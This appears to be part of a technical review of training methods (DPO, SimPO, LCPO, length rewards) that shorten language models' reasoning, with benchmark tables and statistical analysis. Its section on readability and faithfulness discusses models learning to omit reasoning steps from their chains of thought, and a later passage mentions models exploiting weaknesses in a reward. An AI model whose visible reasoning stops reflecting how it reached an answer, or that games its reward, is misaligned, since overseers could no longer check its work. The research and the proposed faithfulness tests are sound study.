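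The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had written itself. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another. After training, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on test requests fell by similar amounts.

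Preference pairs for shortening reasoning are similar, because both responses usually reach the correct answer. By analogy, training could move probability from short correct solutions to wrong ones. The models that Hong and colleagues trained with DPO and SimPO lost almost no accuracy on MATH500, so this evidently happened little on familiar mathematics.

### Why a longer rejected response makes displacement worse

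Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the vectors with which a model represents the text so far, called hidden embeddings. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their score for a pair is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A high score predicts that DPO will lower the chosen response's probability. The score has the same form as the condition that Pan and colleagues derived from gradients.

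Length enters through the sums. For Llama 3 8B on a chat dataset, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive. If they all had the same positive value $c$, the score would be

$$c\,|y_w|\,\big(|y_l|-|y_w|\big)$$

A pair with a chosen response of 1,000 tokens and a rejected one of 3,000 would then score $2{,}000{,}000\,c$. Swapping the labels would give $-6{,}000{,}000\,c$. Training on pairs where the shorter response is chosen should therefore cause more displacement than training on pairs where the longer one is chosen.

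The researchers checked the score on chat data by training three models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. Training on low-scoring pairs raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, while training on higher-scoring pairs lowered them, by more as the score increased. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. Pan and colleagues found a similar drop on reasoning data, where DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses in about three quarters of pairs.

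Razin and colleagues found that simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement. They tried edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only the final embeddings. Their result complicates the claim in *DPO-Shift* (2025) that similarity of meaning between the two responses is an important cause. *DPO-Shift* also reports displacement on test data, which the model did not train on.

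*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a different kind of condition, under which DPO raises a response's probability when its true win rate is higher than the current model's implicit rewards predict. A shortest response that wins every comparison always meets this condition. If its probability still falls, the cause must be how training on one response affects others, which the embedding score is meant to capture.

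One remedy is to drop the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs least likely to cause it, as ranked by a length-adjusted score, raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Without the length adjustment, filtering pairs meant to shorten outputs would tend to discard the ones that differ most in length, which teach brevity most clearly.

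### Falls in GSM8K scores after chat training

Meng and colleagues trained four models on general chat preferences and tested them on GSM8K. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 28.13 | 21.76 | 18.12 | 22.21 | 42.15 |
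| Mistral 7B, instruct | 40.49 | 40.33 | 37.00 | 35.25 | 36.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 46.32 | 38.67 | 39.27 | 31.54 | 50.04 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 68.69 | 49.81 | 43.90 | 50.72 | 64.59 |

SimPO lowered the GSM8K scores of all four models by 5 to 18 points, and DPO substantially lowered three of them. On Llama 3 Instruct, each method's drop amounts to about 240 of the 1,319 questions, far more than chance could produce. The effect on general knowledge was much smaller, with neither method lowering any model's MMLU score by more than 1.7 points.

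Penalising length made chat answers slightly shorter than DPO's for all four models, and the GSM8K scores in the length-regularised column are lower than DPO's for three of them. The researchers chose the settings for chat quality, so these results don't isolate the effect of brevity, but they suggest checking mathematics performance whenever a developer penalises length on chat data.

Meng and colleagues suspect that displacement, the training data, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat format and the test all contributed to the loss in GSM8K accuracy. A larger target margin $\gamma$ lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses. In a later run on Llama 3 Instruct with better-ranked pairs, adding a likelihood term to SimPO recovered about two thirds of the loss, with accuracy at 64.06% compared with 55.65% for plain SimPO. But the term also reduced the length-controlled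 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

The case for displacement as the main cause is still incomplete. Meng and colleagues conclude that losses with a likelihood term maintain mathematics performance, but RRHF, a ranking loss with such a term, is an exception in their own results. It scored 4.78% with the Mistral base model and 58.68% in the later Llama run, where the starting model scored ten points higher.

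### Adding a likelihood term to reasoning pairs

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested a likelihood term directly on reasoning. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat, sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and built up to ten pairs per problem with a correct solution chosen and a wrong one rejected. Their loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

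The second term rewards a higher average log-probability for the chosen solution, and the researchers set $\alpha=1$. The results below come from one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

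Adding the likelihood term raised DPO's score by 11.3 points, or about 149 more questions answered correctly. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training under plain DPO but rose when the loss included the term. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, which may be why it also did worse than the combined loss. Fine-tuning before DPO did not help, so the likelihood term apparently has to be in the loss throughout training.

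Plain DPO still raised accuracy six points above the untrained model's, even though it made the chosen solutions less likely. Displacement therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy below its starting level, but in this experiment it seems to have made the improvement smaller.

After each round, Pang and colleagues sampled new solutions from the latest model and trained again. Accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three rounds. Their pairs differ in correctness, not length, so the experiment doesn't show how well a likelihood term would protect accuracy in a model trained to be brief. When Pan and colleagues added a likelihood term to DPO with pairs that favored shorter responses, accuracy rose on both of their test sets. In other shortening experiments, though, the term seemed to make responses shrink less.

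The formula suggests that the same $\alpha$ would protect long chains of thought less. DPO pushes up the log-probability of each token in the chosen response with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the current margin, and the likelihood term adds a push of $\alpha/|y_w|$. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's push starts at 0.05 and fades as the margin grows. For a 200-token solution, the likelihood term's push is a constant 0.005, which exceeds DPO's once $m$ passes 2.9. For a 2,000-token chain of thought, it is 0.0005, which exceeds DPO's only once $m$ passes 5.3. A developer working with long reasoning would probably have to raise $\alpha$.

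### Hard problems and subjects outside mathematics

Shen and colleagues found the clearest loss on hard problems. Their model's AIME24 score halved after they trained it to always prefer the shortest correct response, although the Tencent group's similar recipe had no clear effect there.

Hong and colleagues ran the widest set of tests, but they trained with their own loss, LCPO, rather than DPO or SimPO, and only on mathematics. GPQA-Diamond is the most reliable part of the GPQA science questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense with fill-in-the-blank sentences. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, AIME25 is the 2025 AIME competition, and HLE-Math has extremely difficult mathematics questions. The question counts for WinoGrande, LiveCodeBench and HLE-Math are inferred from the published percentages.

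| Test set | Questions | 1.5B model: accuracy (%) | 7B model: accuracy (%) | 7B model: change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 46.43 → 46.78 | 65.27 → 64.16 | −55% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 34.85 → 39.39 | 48.99 → 52.53 | −53% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 50.04 → 50.83 | 61.17 → 62.12 | −64% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 18.29 → 18.86 | 33.14 → 33.71 | −34% |
| AIME25 | 30 | 22.71 → 22.23 | 37.50 → 36.87 | −44% |
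| HLE-Math | 976 | 3.07 → 3.48 | 4.30 → 4.51 | −58% |

Brevity learned on mathematics clearly carried over to other subjects. The table is less clear about whether accuracy did too. Each model solved one more LiveCodeBench problem than before. The smaller model's WinoGrande score was at chance level for two-option questions, so it had no room to fall. On HLE-Math, both models started near zero.

Hong and colleagues report a slight average improvement on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and WinoGrande. For the larger model, the average improves only because the three benchmarks have equal weight. That model answered seven more questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond (a 3.54-point gain) and 12 more on WinoGrande, but about 155 fewer on MMLU (a 1.11-point loss), so its overall score would have fallen if every question counted equally. The MMLU loss is also better established than either gain, at about twice its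 standard error, though it is small in practice.

DAST, which uses SimPO, behaved differently outside mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter DAST model wrote 33% more tokens on MMLU, 17% more on GPQA-Diamond and 56% more on WinoGrande than the same model before DAST training. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points on MMLU but fell by 1.01 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.82 points on WinoGrande. The token budgets DAST learned from mathematics problems evidently did not make it brief on these questions, and the extra text brought no clear gain in accuracy.

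### How small test sets hide losses

With fewer questions, a loss in accuracy must be larger to be detectable. The table uses the accuracy of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and assumes one response to each question. The last column gives the true loss that a comparison of two independent scores would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

| Test set | Questions | Starting accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | Loss detected four times in five (points) |
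|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 51.5 | 9.1 | 36 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 49.0 | 3.6 | 14 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 92.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 91.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 14,000 | 65.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Comparing the models question by question usually lowers these thresholds but doesn't change their order. A loss is hardest to detect on the sets with the hardest problems, and the larger mathematics sets consist mostly of problems that are easy for the model. A model could lose ten points on hard problems without showing a detectable loss on either kind of set.

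In Hong and colleagues' 480 attempts at AIME24 problems, the larger model's accuracy fell from 51.46% to 48.75% after LCPO training, a loss of 13 correct answers. The difference has a standard error of up to 3.2 points from random variation between attempts, so the fall could be due to chance. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of the change on these 30 problems, but finding out whether the result holds for others would require testing more problems.

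Comparing test sets can also reveal a small loss. The larger model lost 0.7 to 2.7 points on MATH500, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and AIME24, and gained one to two points on GSM8K and Minerva-Math. Its largest loss was on AIME24, as expected if brevity hurts most on hard competition problems. But the smaller model gained slightly on AIME24 and OlympiadBench, so the pattern does not hold for both models.

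### Less varied attempts

A model can answer more questions correctly on average and yet solve fewer of them when it gets several tries. Researchers measure the second ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 30%, and its pass@16, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, is 99.7%. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy rises to 45%, but pass@16 falls to 50%.

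Training for brevity could make a model's solutions less varied if the shortest solutions to a problem all use the same method. A longer method that works on harder variants would then become rarer. This would matter little to someone who asks for a single answer, but more where software can check many attempts, as with code, or where a developer samples from the model to build the next round of training pairs.

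In theory, DPO should preserve some variety, because two responses with equal rewards keep their relative frequency under its optimal policy. SimPO lacks this property. Hong and colleagues also suggest that DPO helps keep responses diverse, but they did not measure diversity. They found that response lengths on MATH500 varied less after LCPO training, but this does not show whether the variety of methods changed. They sampled 16 attempts at each AIME24 and AMC23 problem, enough to calculate pass@k, but published only the average accuracy.

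Majority voting gives some indirect evidence of how varied a model's solutions are, because taking the most common answer from many samples helps only if the samples differ. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, voting over 32 samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7% before training and from 81.6% to 88.7% after four rounds. The gain shrank from 15.1 points to 7.1, but the trained model also made fewer errors to correct. Voting removed 34% of errors before training and 39% afterwards. On MATH, the gain grew from 6.3 points to 8.3.

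These results give no sign that the model lost useful variety. But a correct answer that appears once in 32 samples never wins the vote, so voting cannot detect whether training removed it. The preference pairs were also unrelated to length, and the training loss included a likelihood term.

Shorter responses also allow more attempts with the same number of tokens. The larger LCPO model used 6,892 tokens per AIME24 attempt, compared with 13,411 before training, so it could make almost two attempts with the tokens one attempt used before. A comparison at equal numbers of attempts doesn't reflect that advantage, so a fair test would also report pass@k at equal numbers of tokens.

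### Readability and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and readable if a person can follow it. A chain can be readable without being faithful, if the argument it presents played no part in producing the answer. It can also be messy and still record every step that led to the answer.

Preference pairs for shortening reward neither property. The usual rules for choosing them use the correctness of the final answer and the token count. Pang and colleagues likewise had a measure of correctness only for the answer, not for the steps. Suppose two responses are correct, but one writes out a substitution and the other skips it. The second is shorter, so it becomes the preferred response, even though a reader can no longer check the substitution. Over many pairs, a model could learn to leave out any step that it can do without writing it down.

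The effect on reasoning depends on how the response is shortened. Trimming from the end, as the Tencent group and Griggs and colleagues did, leaves the first solution whole, and it may be easier to follow without the later rechecks. Training on pairs of untrimmed responses does not guarantee that the solution stays whole. In the example Hong and colleagues give, LCPO cut a 5,465-token response by 79%, and they describe the missing text as unnecessary. But their experiments measured accuracy and length, which cannot show whether the remaining steps produced the answer.

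Compressing every step is the more worrying way to shorten reasoning. For comparison, Hong and colleagues used Chain of Draft, which prompts a model to keep each thinking step to at most five words. It shortened the larger model's GSM8K responses by 75% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Such drafts may work well enough for the model but omit the reasons a reader needs. No preference loss prevents a model from learning this style if it produces correct answers in fewer tokens.

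The closest evidence from DPO itself comes from *Thinking LLMs*, where calculations seem to have moved from the open-ended thoughts into the response, so someone reading only the thoughts would have missed them. The training penalised only long responses, so text can become less informative even when training does not directly shorten it.

The SimPO paper offers one comparison of readability. Meng and colleagues print two answers to a question about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation, and judge the SimPO model's answer better organised than the DPO model's long list. This is a single chat example, which they picked themselves, and it involves no chain of thought.

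Researchers could test faithfulness directly by adding a misleading hint to each question, such as a note that an expert chose option C. Before and after training for length, they would count how often the hint changes the model's answer and how often the chain of thought then mentions the hint. If the trained model followed the hint as often but mentioned it less, its reasoning would have become less faithful. To test readability, they could plant an error in long and shortened solutions and time how quickly people find it. People might take longer with the long solutions, because an error is easy to miss among thousands of tokens of repeated checks.

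## When is reinforcement learning with a length reward the better choice?

Reinforcement learning with a length reward is the better choice when users need to set a token budget, provided the developer has an answer key and enough computing power to keep sampling new responses during training. A fixed set of preference pairs is often enough to cut the length of a small model's mathematical reasoning by about half, and training on it takes much less computing power. It is unclear which approach preserves more accuracy, because researchers testing their own method made most of the comparisons.

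### How a length reward works

The model answers a batch of questions, a program scores each response for correctness and length, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The updated model then answers the next batch. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used the reward

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\;\Big(1-\alpha\,\sigma\Big(\frac{|y|-\mu_x}{s_x}\Big)\Big)$$

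Here $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct responses to question $x$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the reward penalizes length. Suppose correct responses to a question average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and $\alpha=0.2$. A correct response then receives a reward of 0.95 if it is 2,000 tokens long and 0.85 if it is 4,000 tokens long, while a wrong response of any length receives 0.

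The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same question. If all eight responses are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. If some are wrong, the difference in reward between right and wrong responses is about nine times that between short and long ones, so the model mainly learns to answer correctly. Training therefore favors brevity most strongly on questions that the model already answers reliably.

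In a fixed set of preference pairs, both responses usually come from the model as it was before training. If training shortens the model's typical response from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, a pair that rejects a 6,000-token response trains the model against text it now seldom writes. The pairs also don't show whether the new, shorter responses have started to be wrong, whereas reinforcement learning gives those wrong responses zero reward in the next batch.

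With $\alpha=0.1$, a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 responses fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. With $\alpha=0.2$, the model used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME24 than after the same training with no length penalty. Training without the penalty also shortened responses on MATH500 and AIME24, so the length reward accounts for only part of the reduction from the original model.

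Small choices in the algorithm matter. Many implementations divide the difference between a reward and the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every response is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the best response then scores

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$, so a lower price no longer softens the pressure. When Arora and Zanette tried this version, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

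### Training a model to keep to a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question and rewarded the model for obeying it:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]-\alpha\,\big|n-|y|\big|$$

Here $n$ is the requested length and $\alpha=0.0003$, so a correct response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction earns 0.7. Training with this reward produces L1-Exact. A second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as the maximum length. Its reward for a correct response is 0.5 at the maximum, rises as the response gets shorter, and falls gradually to zero as the response exceeds it.

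In one experiment with a length reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, with target lengths from 100 to 4,000 tokens. Its average response length was within about 3% of the request on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. In these averages, responses that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this offsetting, was 18% on mathematics, or about 370 tokens on a request for 2,000. Longer training reduced this error to 10%. Relative to response length, the model used words of self-correction and checking about twice as often with a budget of 4,096 tokens as with a budget of 512.

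### Designs between fixed pairs and full reinforcement learning

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, kept the reward but sampled all the responses before training, as a developer would for DPO. Their reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\bar L(x)}{|y|}-1+\lambda\,\big(A(x,y)-\bar A(x)\big)$$

where $\bar L(x)$ and $\bar A(x)$ are the original model's average length and accuracy on the question, $A(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda=2$. Each response counts by the size of its reward, with no need for a partner. The loss also stops raising a response's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, which limits how far the model moves.

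This reward favors brevity even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model solves a question 75% of the time, in 2,000 tokens on average. A correct response of 1,000 tokens earns 1.5, and so does a wrong one of 500 tokens. This matters less here than it would with fresh samples, because the model cannot generate new, very short guesses during training. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the model it trains for conciseness a reward only when the answer is correct.

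Luo and colleagues compared their method with DPO and with prompting the model for a quick solution. For DPO, they used the two shortest correct solutions to each problem as the chosen responses and the longest available solution as the rejected response. The table gives averages over three mathematics test sets.

| Training or prompt | Marco-o1 7B: accuracy (%) | Marco-o1 7B: tokens | QwQ-32B-Preview: accuracy (%) | QwQ-32B-Preview: tokens |
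|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 932 | 88.2 | 1,717 |
| Quick-solution prompt | 69.9 | 874 | 88.1 | 1,411 |
| DPO | 72.3 | 650 | 88.9 | 1,575 |
| O1-Pruner | 76.8 | 554 | 89.3 | 1,121 |

O1-Pruner gave the shortest responses and the highest accuracy on both models. But the DPO baseline was probably not at its best, since it shortened QwQ's responses less than the prompt did. It cut them by only 9% on MATH, while the Tencent group's DPO run had cut them by 20% on a subset of the same problems. With $\lambda=0$, which removes correctness from the reward, Marco-o1 still scored 74.8% with 527 tokens. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that short answers that haven't been checked for correctness do little harm on familiar mathematics.

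*Think When You Need* (Yang, Lin and Yu, 2025) keeps the fresh samples of reinforcement learning but builds the reward from pairs. The model writes eight responses to a question, and the method compares every pair. A correct response gains 5 points against a wrong one, which loses 5. Between two correct responses, the shorter gains 1 and the longer loses 1. If six of the eight are correct, the shortest correct response totals 15 points, the longest 5, and each wrong one −30. (The example leaves out two artificial responses that the method adds to each group.) Only the order of the lengths matters, so nobody has to choose a penalty per token.

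On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with a length reward used an average of 30% fewer tokens than the same model trained without one. Its accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 49.4% without the length reward. This comparison isolates the effect of the length reward better than a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning would, though each configuration was trained only once. The method also works without an answer key if a judge model picks the better response. On general instructions, a strong reward for brevity shrank the chain of thought almost to nothing. Compared with answers from models of the same size trained without the length reward, the judge still rated the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers about as good and the 7-billion-parameter model's somewhat better.

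### Repeating DPO on fresh samples

A developer can also repeat DPO on new responses from the latest model, which usually becomes the reference model for the next round. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the first two of four rounds produced most of the gain in GSM8K accuracy.

Replacing the reference model weakens the limit on drift. If every round reached its ideal policy for the same reward $r$, then $K$ rounds would give

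$$\pi_K(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

which is the policy that one round would reach with $\beta/K$. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore allow as much change as one round at 0.033. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but the formula helps to explain why answers grew to four times their original length in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' three rounds on chat data. With pairs chosen for brevity, the same process would run the other way. Each round would start from shorter responses and prefer the shortest of those, and only the check for correctness would stop the model from cutting too much.

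### LCPO against L1 and TrEff

Hong and colleagues compared their own preference loss, LCPO, with L1 and with Arora and Zanette's method, which they call TrEff. They trained on 800 responses (400 pairs) with LCPO, and they list 24,800 training responses for TrEff and 645,000 for L1. But they sampled about 22,000 responses to find their pairs, so the gap with TrEff is smaller than the training counts suggest.

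The table shows average changes relative to DeepSeek's R1-Distill models across six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores and token counts. It also shows the 7-billion-parameter models' results on AIME24, where the larger R1-Distill model scored 51.5% with 13,411 tokens.

| Method | 1.5B: accuracy (points) | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy (points) | 7B: tokens | 7B, AIME24: accuracy (%) | 7B, AIME24: tokens |
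|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | +0.1 | −58% | −0.3 | −54% | 48.8 | 6,892 |
| TrEff | −1.1 | −50% | −1.9 | −42% | 48.1 | 10,204 |
| L1-Exact | −2.4 | −47% | −9.1 | −24% | 21.0 | 3,442 |
| L1-Max | −1.1 | −47% | −7.4 | −54% | 25.0 | 3,560 |

L1-Exact lost 30 points on AIME24 because it was held to a token budget. It wrote between 3,300 and 3,700 tokens on all six sets, which doubled its output on GSM8K and cut it by three quarters on AIME24. The LCPO model used twice as many tokens as L1-Exact on the AIME24 competition problems. A fairer test would give both models the same number of tokens, either by cutting off the LCPO model or by training L1 for longer budgets.

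The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters has another flaw, this time in L1's favour. Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, whereas LCPO started from R1-Distill. L1's accuracy change in the table therefore includes the effect of that earlier training as well as of its length training.

TrEff is the more informative comparison because it also lets the model choose its own length. At 7 billion parameters, its reductions in length ranged from 79% on GSM8K to 21% on OlympiadBench, while LCPO's stayed between 49% and 65%. On GSM8K, TrEff used less than half as many tokens as LCPO (357 against 796) but scored lower (89.4% against 93.0%), so it may have shortened easy answers too much. On OlympiadBench, LCPO's answers were shorter and 2.5 points more accurate. On AIME24, the two differed by only three correct attempts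 out of 480. These results favour LCPO, but they cover only one released TrEff model, trained with one strength of length penalty.

Researchers who developed reward-based methods have found the opposite. In Luo and colleagues' test, DPO did worse than O1-Pruner. Arora and Zanette trained the R1-Distill models with DPO on the shortest and longest correct responses, and judged the results worse than cutting off the original model's responses at a token limit. Their DPO runs at a learning rate of 0.000005 produced no meaningful shortening, but Hong and colleagues used the same rate and the same 7-billion-parameter model and shortened MATH500 responses by 33%. Other parts of the set-up must explain the difference, so Arora and Zanette's result is weak evidence against DPO itself.

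Kimi Team developed both kinds of training for its own model, so it had less reason to favour either, and it got better accuracy per token from reinforcement learning. As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have compared LCPO, L1 and TrEff from the same starting model at matched token counts.

### What developers of released models have done

Open developers have used preference training on reasoning models for several purposes, including shortening their output. Sky-T1-32B-Flash is the clearest example of a release trained with SimPO to be brief. Kimi Team tried DPO for the same purpose. The developers of CantoneseLLM v2 used DPO to restore reasoning that their model had begun to omit.

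The Allen Institute for AI added a DPO stage to Olmo 3 Think to make it more capable. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's chains of thought made the model worse. Following Geng and colleagues, the developers instead paired those responses with worse ones and trained the model on the contrast. This improved results on many benchmarks. The model would also learn any consistent difference in length between the better and worse responses, although the developers were not targeting length.

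Hugging Face's documentation for *SmolLM3* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters, lists training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then supervised fine-tuning, then anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. Weights & Biases, which makes machine-learning tools, describes the last stage as a way to match human preferences and reports that the developers merged the resulting model with an earlier version to protect its performance on long texts. Preference training can therefore require a repair even when nobody is trying to change the length of reasoning.

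The South Korean company Naver chose a length reward for HyperCLOVA X THINK so that users could control the cost of reasoning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with L1-Exact's reward and about 100 with L1-Max's. The budgets ran from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and the largest was four times the longest target in the original L1 experiments. The method therefore allows longer budgets than L1 used on AIME24. L1's budget there was limited by the original training run, which its developers had kept short to save computing power.

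Closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish little about how they train the length of their models' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell how much they rely on preference pairs or on length rewards.

### Compute, answer keys, budgets and drift

Training on fixed pairs takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues' whole pipeline took roughly 10 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. TrEff took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours, on newer hardware, even though the two methods sampled similar numbers of responses. One likely reason is that each TrEff update has to wait for the slowest of 256 responses. Yang and colleagues used 32 GPUs for about 72 hours, or 2,300 GPU-hours. But a developer who already runs reinforcement learning for accuracy can add a length reward with only a few lines of code.

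An answer key helps both approaches, but reinforcement learning depends on it more. With fixed pairs, a developer can inspect the labels before training, and Su and colleagues managed without checking answers at all. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to score responses that nobody has seen yet, and the model may find ones that exploit the reward's weaknesses. A judge model can replace the answer key, but it must run throughout training.

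If an application needs responses to have a particular number of tokens, the evidence favours a reward like L1's. Training on pairs of short and long responses teaches a model to write generally shorter or longer responses, but a user cannot then ask it for 2,000 tokens on one question and 8,000 on the next. TrEff cannot target an exact length either. Even L1 misses its target on individual responses, so enforcing a strict limit still requires software that stops the model.

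Drift can ruin both training on fixed pairs and reinforcement learning. In *GroupDPO* (2026), which extends DPO from pairs to groups of responses, one run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model averaged 38.2% on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. A run with the same $\beta$ and an added likelihood term averaged 50.6% after 500 steps and 46.5% after 1,139. In reinforcement learning, such a collapse would have appeared as a fall in reward, but a badly designed reward can also cause drift. He and colleagues' length penalty, for example, eventually produced longer, incoherent wrong answers. A developer who trains on fixed pairs can get much of the same protection by sampling new responses to held-out problems about every 50 steps and stopping when accuracy starts to fall.
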